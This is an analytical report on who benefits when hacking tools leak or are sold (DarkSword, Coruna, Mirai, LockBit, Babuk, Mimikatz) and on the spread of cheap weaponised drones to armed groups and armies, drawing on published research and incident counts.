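Criminals quickly added the exploit to kits that they rented to other criminals. The security firm FireEye found that two Chinese espionage groups had also used it in phishing emails before Flash's maker, Adobe, issued a fix on 8 July. One of them, Buckeye, could evidently get such exploits without help, since Symantec lists zero-day attacks by the group in 2010 and 2014. It still used the leaked exploit during the few days when it worked on fully updated computers. Perhaps Buckeye wanted to save its own exploits for later, or had no Flash exploit ready. Either way, it benefited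 from the leak, so a release can help even those who already have the capability.

### Coruna

Coruna, the kit of 23 iPhone exploits, probably also began with a top-tier state. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris said its hacking division, Trenchant, developed at least part of the kit. Google found that two of the exploits used the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, an attack on the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Russia blamed on the United States. If these accounts are right, suspected Russian spies attacked Ukrainians with a kit related to one that Americans had used against Russians.

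Peter Williams, a former head of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to The Record, prosecutors accused him of selling at least eight exploit components, and the case involved Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises to customers outside NATO. Such tools can change hands this way, but it remains unclear how Coruna itself got out, according to Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit*.

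When criminals operating from China later used the kit, they reached at least 42,000 devices, according to an iVerify estimate in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). Their own work seems to have taken much less skill than building the kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group learned the kit's name because the criminals had mistakenly deployed a test version with its internal labels still readable. They added software that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, and did not need to understand the exploits to make money from them.

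### DarkSword

DarkSword is a newer iPhone kit, and nobody has publicly identified who built it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traced its use from November 2025 to March 2026:

- An unidentified group attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat website.
- The Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense was linked to attacks in Turkey, and one of its customers to attacks in Malaysia.
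- The suspected Russian espionage group that had earlier used Coruna attacked visitors to Ukrainian websites.

These users differed in how well they handled the kit. Errors in the first group's software sent some iPhones an exploit meant for a different version of Apple's operating system, iOS. The version linked to PARS Defense sent the right exploit and encrypted it in transit. The suspected Russian group's version also sent the right exploit. The Russian campaign started later, but its version could not attack iOS 18.7 as the other two could, so a state-backed group does not necessarily have the best copy of a tool.

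By late March someone had posted DarkSword on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, note that outsiders almost never see the full source code of a kit like this. Source code is more useful to a skilled attacker than a finished program because it is easier to change and learn from.

One of the first known users after the leak was another state-backed group. On 26 March, attackers sent emails carrying the kit to targets including Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician. Proofpoint attributed the emails to TA446, a group linked to Russia. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Proofpoint had never seen TA446 target Apple devices before and said the leaked kit had enabled it to do so. SecurityWeek adds that the group used DarkSword against a broader range of targets, including financial, legal and educational organisations.

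Two Russian-linked groups used the same kit, but one had it by December 2025 and the other apparently got it from the leak. Intelligence services keep secrets from each other, and a state's hacking units may not share their tools. The claim that states already have a capability may therefore be true of only some of a state's units.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also lists DarkSword in the toolkit of an espionage group that it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russia. The group used AI to run much of its operation and built custom tools for attacking Windows, but it relied on DarkSword for iPhones. Anthropic does not say when the group got the kit, so the group may not have benefited from the leak. The case does show that a well-resourced attacker will fill a gap with a tool that others also have.

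Use of the leaked code then spread further. In August, Antipov (2026), in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, reported that seven or eight independent groups were using it. In October, Abdullahi (2026), in *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts*, described a website that offered preorders for a new iPhone and tried to infect visitors with the kit. No one has published an estimate of the damage any of these groups did, so DarkSword is much better evidence of who adopted a leaked kit than of who did the most harm.

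### Why patching decides how long a leak helps

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

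The study measures the disclosure of flaws, which differs slightly from the publication of exploit code. It may also have missed secret attacks on a few people, since 11 million computers are a small sample of the world's. But the pattern matches EternalBlue and Coruna, which a few attackers used quietly for a long time before many others used them on a mass scale.

Disclosure usually comes with a fix, which reduces the number of vulnerable machines, but this growth is still possible because people install fixes slowly. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten common programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. By the time an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers with the fix was at most 14%. Automatic updates have probably raised that share since, but WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, and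 NotPetya 105 days after.

The delay matters more to some attackers than to others. Suppose that 100 million computers have a flaw, and that every 60 days half of those still vulnerable are fixed. After a year, about 1.5 million are still vulnerable. If an intelligence service wants to get into one particular ministry, the chance that a given computer there is still vulnerable is about 1.5%, and probably lower, because ministries tend to update faster than average. A criminal who will steal from anyone still has about 1.5 million possible victims.

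The top tier therefore loses most of an exploit's value soon after the fix, while less selective attackers can keep using it for years. The Coruna kit, for example, works on iPhones up to iOS 17.2.1. Apple fixed one of its main flaws in January 2024, but the criminals operating from China were still using the kit nearly two years later.

It also matters whether the fix or the leak comes first. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the leak, and the damage would presumably have been far worse if the Shadow Brokers had published first. With Hacking Team, the leak came first, so for a few days the exploit was valuable to everyone, including Buckeye. DarkSword falls in between. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) says the fixes first shipped in 2025, months before the kit appeared on GitHub. Yet iVerify (2026) estimated in March that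 up to 270 million devices were still running vulnerable versions, while SecurityWeek (2026) cites an iVerify estimate of roughly 200 million. On 1 April, after the leak, Apple made the fixes available to more phones still running iOS 18.

Attackers can keep improving the rest of an exploit kit after the flaws it uses are fixed. In August 2026, iVerify found a new DarkSword variant on a bank employee's iPhone. According to *Gefahr für iPhones* (Schwarzenbach, 2026), the variant used no new flaws but installed much more capable spyware. Whoever built it evidently thought enough phones still lacked the update to make the work worthwhile.

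## Who uses hacking tools once anyone can download or rent them?

The agencies that lost EternalBlue and similar exploits never meant to share them. Many other attack tools come from criminals, who write them for profit, or from security professionals, who write them to test their clients' defences. These tools are better evidence of how packaging affects who uses a tool, because they have reached the public in forms that take very different amounts of skill to use.

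### How a tool reaches people who could not build it

When a tool's source code leaks, anyone can read and change it, but turning it into a working attack still takes some programming. A builder removes most of that work. Cisco Talos, a security research team, describes ransomware builders as programs with an ordinary user interface. The attacker chooses some options and gets customised ransomware without seeing any code.

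Renting can take even less skill. Someone who rents a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, only has to choose a target. In ransomware services, by contrast, the developers write the ransomware and often run a site for negotiating with victims, while "affiliates" break into organisations and install it. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* reports that affiliates of LockBit, one of the most widespread of these services, could keep up to 80% of each ransom. The developers could therefore receive $200,000 from a $1 million payment without taking part in the break-in. LockBit also paid up to $50,000 to people who reported flaws that would let victims recover their files for free.

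This arrangement gives affiliates software they could not have written and lets developers profit from more break-ins than they could carry out themselves.

Less-skilled criminals can also buy cheap, crude ransomware. Sophos found it on sale for a single payment on forums they use, and compared it to cheap, badly made handguns. None of it appeared on ransomwatch, an index of ransomware groups. The buyers may have achieved little, or nobody may have noticed what they did.

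### Mirai

Mirai is malware that takes over routers, cameras and video recorders by trying common default passwords. Its operators used the hijacked devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* names Mirai's creators as three Americans, who were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. According to Security Today's *3 Plead Guilty in Mirai Botnet-Related Charges* (2017), they had also rented it out, so a few other attackers could use Mirai before its release.

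Paras Jha, one of Mirai's three creators, posted its source code on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016) says he hoped that copies would help hide his own botnet. Newer botnets overtook his in about two weeks.

That timing comes from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, who followed Mirai for seven months. They recorded its search for victims across 4.7 million internet addresses and analysed more than 1,000 malware samples. They found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though one person may have run several of them.

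Copying Mirai evidently took little skill. The botnet that grew largest, judging by traffic at one American internet provider, showed no sign of changes to its code over time, while another whose operator kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of 33.

The largest botnet also carried out the best-known Mirai attack. On 21 October, three weeks after the code's release, it hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming servers and disrupted the other sites by accident. Thiessen and O'Brien reported that prosecutors did not blame Mirai's authors for the attack because the code was already public. An attacker with modest skills and a petty motive can evidently do serious harm.

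The release led to many new attackers but no lasting growth in the number of devices they controlled. Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices by September 2016. The total briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after someone added an exploit for home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The study's hourly counts show no doubling before the router exploit appeared, although Softpedia reported on 19 October that copies of Mirai had more than doubled the number of infected devices. Many of the botnets competed for the same badly protected devices. Their malware removed rival infections, and some operators attacked each other's control servers.

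States began using Mirai much later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and its partners described a China-linked botnet that used Mirai-family malware. The US Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* attributes it to state-sponsored hackers working for a Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group. New Zealand's NCSC's *Cyber security agencies call out PRC-linked ‘botnet’ and provide mitigation advice* dates it to mid-2021, almost five years after the release, and says it had more than 260,000 devices in June 2024. It was about as large as the original Mirai, but the agencies warned that its operators could use it to hide their identity while breaking into other networks. In this case, a capability spread from three young criminals to hackers working for one of the world's leading cyber powers.

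### Babuk and LockBit 3.0

The ransomware gang Babuk appeared in 2021. Its builder leaked that June, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators*, and its source code leaked in September. The code included a program for attacking ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine.

SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* found little sign that anyone had adapted the leaked Babuk code before the second half of 2022. By mid-2023, ten ransomware families were using versions of its ESXi program. SentinelLABS identified them by compiling the leaked code and comparing it with later samples, which is more reliable than going by a group's name or ransom note. For example, Cisco Talos lists ESXiArgs as a Babuk descendant, but SentinelLABS compared the code and found little similarity.

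Conti, a large gang with middle managers and a human resources department, may have benefited from the Babuk leak. Leaked chats from early 2021 show it struggling to get its own ESXi program to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and a related prototype closely resembles Babuk's code. SentinelLABS thinks Conti may have used the leaked code, but both gangs might also have hired the same developer. If Conti did use the code, the leak gave a well-organised middle-tier group something it had tried and failed to build.

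The ransomware LockBit 3.0 spread faster. Security companies first detected it in June 2022, and its builder, the software used to generate it, leaked that September. Cisco Talos says that affiliates leaked the builder in protest at the group's policies. Almost immediately after the leak, Kaspersky investigated an attack in which a previously unknown group had used LockBit 3.0 with its own ransom note. Kaspersky later analysed 396 samples, of which 312 came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs. In 77 samples the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. Outsiders may have made more, since some could have kept the name to frighten victims.

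Babuk also had a builder, so packaging may not explain the difference in speed. Attacks on ESXi need more specialised knowledge than attacks on ordinary Windows computers. SentinelLABS also notes that researchers pay less attention to attacks on ESXi, so early copies may have gone unnoticed.

Attackers' use of the leaked tools is better evidence that packaging helps low-tier attackers make use of a capability. Most of the LockBit samples used the builder's default settings or changed them only slightly, though Kaspersky points out that haste or laziness could also explain this. SentinelLABS found that groups with fewer resources were less likely to change Babuk's code much. ITPro's *Organizations warned of ransomware risk from smaller operators* quotes a researcher who described one set of Babuk users who only replaced the payment address in the ransom note with their own, and another who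 added features. His team also followed a small-time hacker whose demands rose from hundreds of dollars to thousands while the hacker experimented with at least two leaked builders. A released tool can therefore help a novice improve over time, which a comparison made on the day of release would miss.

Lone criminals depend on leaked ransomware more than organised gangs, which often have their own, according to Kaspersky research published by Zawya. Hacktivists have also used it. Kaspersky found LockBit and Babuk in the toolkit of Head Mare, a group that attacks Russian companies, and says some similar groups have no tools of their own. BI.ZONE's *threat actors use leaked source code to attack Russian companies* (2023) reports more than 40 attacks, as of September 2023, by three groups using leaked Babuk, Conti or LockBit code.

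Newcomers usually demand much less money. Cisco Talos found that users of leaked code and builders demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while established gangs typically demanded millions. But as with WannaCry, the size of the ransom is a poor measure of the harm, because a small firm may lose its files even when the attacker demands only $4,000.

A builder also doesn't get the attacker into a network. Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes an attacker who already had an administrator's password and set up the ransomware to spread through the victim's network by itself. Most users of the leaked builder made no such changes. The leak probably helped this attacker more than it helped novices, because the attacker already knew how to carry out the rest of the attack.

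Leaked builders are also harder to stop than services. In February 2024, police from ten countries took over LockBit's systems and obtained keys for recovering victims' files. Kaspersky found that these keys did not work on files encrypted with the leaked builder, because the independent attackers had never shared their keys with LockBit. The builder also continued to circulate. Allender and Sirokova (2025) found that a program criminals were promoting as "Babuk 2.0" was LockBit 3.0 under another name.

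### Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz, the password-stealing tool later used in NotPetya, to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. He reported the weakness to Microsoft in 2011, but the company replied that only an attacker who already controlled the machine could exploit it. Delpy realised that the stolen passwords would let an intruder move to other computers on the same network, and he published the program that May.

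State attackers began using Mimikatz almost at once, according to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*. The first known case was the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The attackers created fake certificates for Google and spied on the Gmail accounts of several hundred thousand Iranian users. Mimikatz's creator, Benjamin Delpy, had then published only the finished program. He released the source code after a 2012 conference in Russia, where he found a stranger at his laptop and another man demanded a copy of his work. He wanted defenders to learn from it too.

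Criminals also adopted Mimikatz, using it in the Carbanak attacks on banks and in Conti's 2022 attack on the Costa Rican government. Malpedia's *MimiKatz*, an entry in a malware encyclopedia, lists espionage groups such as APT10 alongside the criminal group Anunak, and cites reports as recent as October 2026.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for controlling computers after a break-in. It is meant for professional testers who imitate real attackers, but pirated copies have circulated for years, so there is no single release date for a before-and-after comparison like the one for Mirai. Attackers in different tiers use it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* lists Aquatic Panda, an espionage group linked to China, among its users. Synacktiv's *PrideLocker* describes a criminal attack that combined Cobalt Strike and a Babuk descendant with custom tools, so even attackers who can write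 their own software use other people's.

| Tool | Known users before release | How it became available | How soon others used it | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Its three creators and their customers | Source code, September 2016 | Within about two weeks | Criminals, then state-sponsored hackers |
| Babuk | One ransomware gang | Builder, June 2021; source code, September 2021 | Few known copies until late 2022 | Ransomware gangs, hacktivists |
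| LockBit 3.0 | A ransomware service and its affiliates | Builder, September 2022 | Almost immediately | Lone criminals, rival gangs, hacktivists |
| Mimikatz | None except its author | Finished program, May 2011; source code later | Within months | States, criminals, hacktivists |
| Cobalt Strike | Professional testers | Commercial sale and pirated copies | No clear starting date | States, criminals |

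More capable attackers sometimes adopt a tool before the lower tiers do. State attackers were the first known malicious users of Mimikatz, perhaps because stealing passwords inside a network is most useful to someone who can already get into one. Mirai doesn't require the skill to break into a network first, and criminals were the first to adopt it.

### Litvak's map of free hacking tools

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, studied more broadly which attackers used open-source offensive tools, which are hacking tools whose code anyone can download (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). He focused particularly on code libraries, which attackers build into larger programs and which are often missing from published reports on attacks. He compiled dozens of these libraries in many different ways, recorded the resulting patterns, and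 searched for them in Intezer's collection of malware.

The resulting map covered 129 tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak looked for them among low-level malware gangs, elite financial crime groups and state-sponsored groups, which correspond roughly to the three tiers. He found many previously unknown connections and concluded that more and more attackers were relying on open-source projects for some of their capabilities.

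Some of these attackers worked for states. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that a search for the free library MemoryModule turned up many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and that security products had almost entirely missed them.

The map shows who used a tool but not how much it helped them. A state group that copied a library to save a week's work counts the same as a gang that could not have operated without it. The map also includes only attacks that somebody has found and attributed. There seems to be no newer count of this kind. The MITRE catalogue is more current and names many state and criminal groups that obtained tools such as Mimikatz, but it does not measure how common each tool is in each tier.

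### Why states use tools they could build themselves

In 2018 the NCSC and agencies from four allied countries reported that even the most sophisticated hacking groups used common, publicly available tools. One was PowerShell Empire, a program for moving through a network after a break-in. SecureWorld quotes the agencies as saying the program had become increasingly popular with hostile states and organised criminals.

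The simplest reason to use free tools is cost. Softpedia's *The malicious tools involved in incidents around the globe* explains that the attackers also had more advanced methods but used free tools when the job did not call for anything more complex. Delpy continues to update Mimikatz for new versions of Windows at no charge, so an agency that uses it can put its own programmers to work on problems that nobody has solved for them. Using a free tool also avoids exposing a secret one, which a victim might discover and copy, as Buckeye probably did with the NSA's.

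Free tools also give attackers the same deniability as a published exploit, since hundreds of groups might have used Mimikatz. Attackers can also hide behind hijacked devices, so that the victim sees an attack coming from somebody's home router. According to TechRadar, a 2026 advisory from ten countries said that most Chinese state-sponsored groups now use networks of such devices, though not necessarily ones built with Mirai.

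But defenders know these tools well. Malpedia notes that security software usually detects and deletes Mimikatz. A state therefore still needs its own tools, or at least heavily modified ones, against a well-defended target. It mostly gains capacity and deniability from commodity tools.

### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Security professionals have argued for years about whether to publish tools like Mimikatz, and publicly available AI attack frameworks now raise the same question. Critics say that publication saves attackers the time and money they would otherwise spend writing their own tools, such as password stealers, and rewriting them whenever defenders learn to block them. Supporters reply that testers need realistic tools, that defenders learn from them, and that they help train newcomers in a field short of skilled people. Litvak noted in *The OST map* (2020) that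 little research supported either side.

The critics' best evidence is how widely attackers use these tools. Spies used Mimikatz within months of its publication, and it later helped NotPetya spread. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* says that malicious use of testing tools has increased. But wide use does not show what attackers would have done without them. One programmer wrote Mimikatz, so an intelligence agency could surely have written something similar. A small gang might have had to buy a substitute or do without, so it probably gained more from the release.

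Supporters can point to specific benefits for defenders. Litvak found the hidden Lazarus samples by searching for free code, and code is harder for attackers to disguise than the text inside a program. Cisco Talos says researchers can study leaked ransomware to write rules that detect new variants. Hartong (2020), in *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, argues that the more mature detection teams benefit from published tools. A bank with such a team can turn a new tool into a detection rule within days, while a dentist's office has to wait for its antivirus supplier. Hartong proposed to reduce this gap by publishing detection rules that any organisation could use.

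Mimikatz also supports the argument that publication forces companies to fix flaws. Microsoft dismissed Delpy's private report in 2011, but in 2013, with the tool in public use, it added a way to turn off the vulnerable feature in Windows 8.1. It later turned the feature off by default in Windows 10. This is decent evidence that publication worked where a private warning failed, but the fix was slow. It is also incomplete, because Mimikatz still works on outdated versions of Windows, and an intruder with enough control over a newer version can turn the feature back on.

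## Who gained from cheap drones?

Hacking tools cost almost nothing to copy, so they may be a poor guide to how other capabilities spread. Drones offer a comparison outside software. At the start of this century, only a few air forces could use a drone to find a target and attack it. Fifteen years later, an armed group could buy a camera drone from an ordinary shop and adapt it to drop explosives. Armed groups and armies bought the same drones that manufacturers were selling to hobbyists and photographers, so the capability spread without a leak or theft.

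| Date | What happened | Rough price per drone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | The United States begins using armed Predator drones in Afghanistan | $4 million |
| November 2004 | Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, flies an Iranian-supplied drone over northern Israel | Not public |
| 2010 | The French company Parrot launches a toy drone that people steer with a phone | $300 |
| January 2013 | The Chinese company DJI launches the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone that can carry a camera | $680 |
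| From 2023 | Russia and Ukraine use small exploding drones in very large numbers | $400 to $500 |

A Predator could stay in the air for most of a day and carry guided missiles, while an early DJI Phantom flew for about ten minutes. Cheap drones offered a modest version of the capability, which let people see an enemy from above and hit a target fairly precisely.

In *Power to the People* (2020), a history of how new technologies have armed rebels and terrorists, Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that when a technology is cheap, simple and widely available, as dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle were, small groups find lethal uses for it that its makers never planned. Drones fit this pattern. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the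 first time in 2025.

That is good evidence of wide adoption, but a militia that attacked once counts the same as one that attacked every day. It also covers only organised groups, such as insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. Most of the well-documented users belong in the middle tier. According to the common argument, the low tier of lone attackers and petty criminals should benefit, but they hardly appear in the evidence.

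### Islamic State

The best-studied early user is Islamic State, which had no air force but held large parts of Iraq and Syria. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes how quickly its drone attacks grew. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. By the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. An American general said that 70 of its drones flew within 24 hours at one point in early 2017 and nearly stopped the Iraqi advance. Troops could respond only with small arms.

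Military officials believed that these bombings killed a little over a dozen people. Even three months at the lower rate would be 180 bombings, so most evidently killed nobody. The number of injured is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone victims a day.

The number of people killed by the bombs also understates what Islamic State gained. Its drone operators guided suicide car bombers through the streets and helped mortar crews aim. Residents of Mosul were afraid to leave their homes. The group's relative improvement was large because it had started with almost nothing in the air.

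Turning a shop-bought drone into a weapon took only simple changes, which a bright teenager could probably have made. Making enough of these weapons was much harder. Islamic State had factories, captured explosives and a central office that set standards for its weapons. Its drone crews filled in a four-page form with checks before and after each flight. It bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through businesses that two Bangladeshi brothers ran in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. This fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which organisation matters as well as money.

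The group could also lose the capability. In September 2017, after it had lost Mosul, there were only seven reported sightings of its drones.

### Cartels and guerrillas

Mexican cartels had money and experienced fighters before cheap drones arrived, but could rarely attack from the air. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a study by NCITE, an American terrorism research centre, which found 221 armed drone incidents by cartels and other criminal groups from 2021 to 2025. Only 27 of the incidents were deadly, and they killed 77 people in total. That is a tiny share of the killing in Mexico, which had about 30,000 murders in most of those years.

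The number of attacks is uncertain. Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* reports 260 in 2023 alone, more than NCITE found in five years. Journalists in cartel territory often censor themselves, and many attacks in remote areas probably go unreported. Attacks have continued, with at least 54 in the first eight months of 2026.

Cartels may also value drones more for coercion than for killing. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) describes Håvard Haugstvedt's study of 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024. He argues that cartels bomb from the air to coerce people, much as air forces have tried to do on a far larger scale. Death counts leave out people who flee their villages. NCITE found that the most common targets were civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs.

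Growth has been faster in Colombia, where guerrilla groups finance themselves through cocaine and illegal mining. The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333 for the same years. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) cites Colombia's human rights ombudswoman, who counted 121 attacks from January to May 2026, up 146% on the same months of 2025. Those 121 attacks killed 21 people and injured 145. Security forces were the main targets, but about a third of the victims were civilians.

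The guerrillas can now strike a police station without approaching it, which is a gain in capability, but their capacity is still limited. All of Colombia's armed groups together carried out 121 attacks, fewer than one a day.

### Armies that bought in bulk

Russia and Ukraine have used small drones on a much larger scale. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video into a target, where they explode. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, after buying more than 1.5 million in 2024. At $500 each, the 4.5 million drones would cost about $2.3 billion. A country at war can raise that much, but a cartel would struggle to spend it on one type of weapon.

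Both armies could already kill at a distance with artillery, missiles and aircraft. Cheap drones added capacity by giving small units their own guided weapons, which they could use against a single soldier or car that would not have justified a missile. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), Horowitz calls this combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". Armies previously had to choose between the two.

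The harm to civilians is better documented than the harm to soldiers. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024. The increase continued in 2026, with 418 killed and 2,437 injured in the first half of the year, according to UN data cited in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks*. The mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that these drones harmed more civilians in June than in any earlier month of the full-scale war. People near the front told the monitors that they felt hunted while shopping or walking their dogs.

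Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of the civilian casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Ukraine was defending itself and is hardly a malicious actor in the ordinary sense, but its drone purchases show how much more a state can buy than an armed group.

| Users | Tier | Period | Recorded drone attacks | Recorded deaths |
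|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Middle | 2016–17 | 60 to more than 100 a month at the peak | More than a dozen |
| Mexican criminal groups | Mostly middle | 2021–25 | 221 | 77 |
| Colombian armed groups | Middle | January–May 2026 | 121 | 21 |
| Russian and Ukrainian armies, short-range drones only | Top and middle | 2025 | No reliable total | 577 civilians; soldiers not included |
| Sudan's army and its opponents | Middle | 2025 | No total | At least 2,670 |

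Counting only civilians, short-range drones in Ukraine killed more than seven times as many people in one year as NCITE found drones had killed in Mexico in five years. Including soldiers would make the gap much wider.

Some of these civilians might have died from artillery if the drones had not existed, so the uplift is smaller than the number killed by drones. But drones seem to have done more than replace other weapons. Civilian deaths from short-range drones rose by 351 between 2024 and 2025. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) shows that civilian deaths from all weapons rose by 322 between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. If drones had only replaced artillery, deaths from all weapons should have stayed about the same. This check is rough because the use of other weapons also changed and the periods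 do not quite match.

Comparing wars with crime also exaggerates the effect of the technology. Russia invaded a large country, and with almost any weapon it would have killed more people than a cartel. The comparison does show that states can benefit enormously from something anyone can buy, even though they already have better weapons. ACLED found that government forces were directly involved in 74% of violent events worldwide in 2025, so a cheap weapon that suits armies will reach most of the world's conflicts.

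Sudan is harder to interpret. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's count that drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including both fighters and civilians. Deaths rose by 600% in a year but attacks by only 81%, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. Better weapons or different targets seem to explain that increase better than a larger number of drones alone. Both sides reportedly get their drones from or through other countries, and many of the drones are military models rather than consumer products.

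There is still a strong case that armed groups gained most relative to what they could do before. Allen (2026) argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access has given non-state groups an advantage and that African governments will need layered defences. A government that was the only side with aircraft loses an important advantage when its opponents can attack from the air, even if they rarely do. Daily Maverick (2025) similarly describes drones as narrowing the gap between armed groups and African armies. However, states seem to have caused the most additional harm.

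### How much do state sponsors explain?

The most capable non-state users had sources of drones besides shops. Iran has supplied Hezbollah with drones since at least 2004. In 2018, UN investigators concluded that one of the drones used by the Houthis, the movement that controls northern Yemen, was virtually identical to an Iranian model. The Houthis' longer-range drones can reach other countries. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* describes their attack on Abu Dhabi on 17 January 2022, in which they combined drones with ballistic missiles. No group has assembled anything comparable from camera drones.

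Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, write that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, where Hamas and the Houthis have attracted most attention. Both have had Iranian support, so sponsors may explain most of the attacks. But Islamic State, which had no sponsor, was based in the same region, and the region has also had several long wars. Without a breakdown by group, the 90% figure can't show how much sponsors matter.

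Sponsors can also provide training and information. Seneweb's *From Donbass to the Malian desert* reports that the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg separatist group in Mali, uses drone methods it learned from Ukrainian services. The FLA was fighting Mali's army and its Russian allies, so Ukraine had a reason to help. eNCA's *From Donbas to the desert* adds that a Ukrainian intelligence official implied in July 2024 that Kyiv had given Tuareg rebels information for an attack that killed dozens of Russian mercenaries and Malian soldiers. The FLA later seized the northern city of Kidal, where its fighters paraded in April 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026). It is unclear how much drones contributed to that victory.

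Other groups have managed without much help. ADF Magazine's *Drone terror rising* (2026) quotes Rassler as saying that African extremists' drone innovations are "mostly homegrown". These extremists can learn from footage of the war in Ukraine on YouTube or Instagram. One such group is JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that sometimes fights alongside the FLA. According to ADF Magazine, analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM and the FLA carried out more than half of them. Separate totals for the two groups would help show how much difference Ukraine's support made.

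Evidence from Myanmar also points to the open market. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones among the country's armed groups to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, informal networks and improvised production.

So many groups have armed drones probably because drones are available on the open market. The few groups that can hit an airport hundreds of kilometres away can do so largely because they have sponsors. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* points to a combination of causes: outside support, members' technical knowledge, and how much territory a group controls, especially transport routes.

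A sponsor also chooses whom to arm, which makes its help more like a service for vetted users than a public release. But the sponsor cannot fully control what happens afterwards. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are now working with two Somali groups, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State, to develop their drones. A capability Iran gave to one ally may therefore reach groups Iran would not have chosen.

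### Where the comparison with software fails

Someone has to buy or build every drone. If a group loses a $1,000 drone in each attack, a hundred attacks a month would cost it $100,000, which Islamic State could afford, but 100,000 attacks would cost $100 million. A computer worm or a botnet like Mirai has no such limit. The cost of each attack therefore limits how many attacks a small group can carry out much more when it uses drones than when it uses software.

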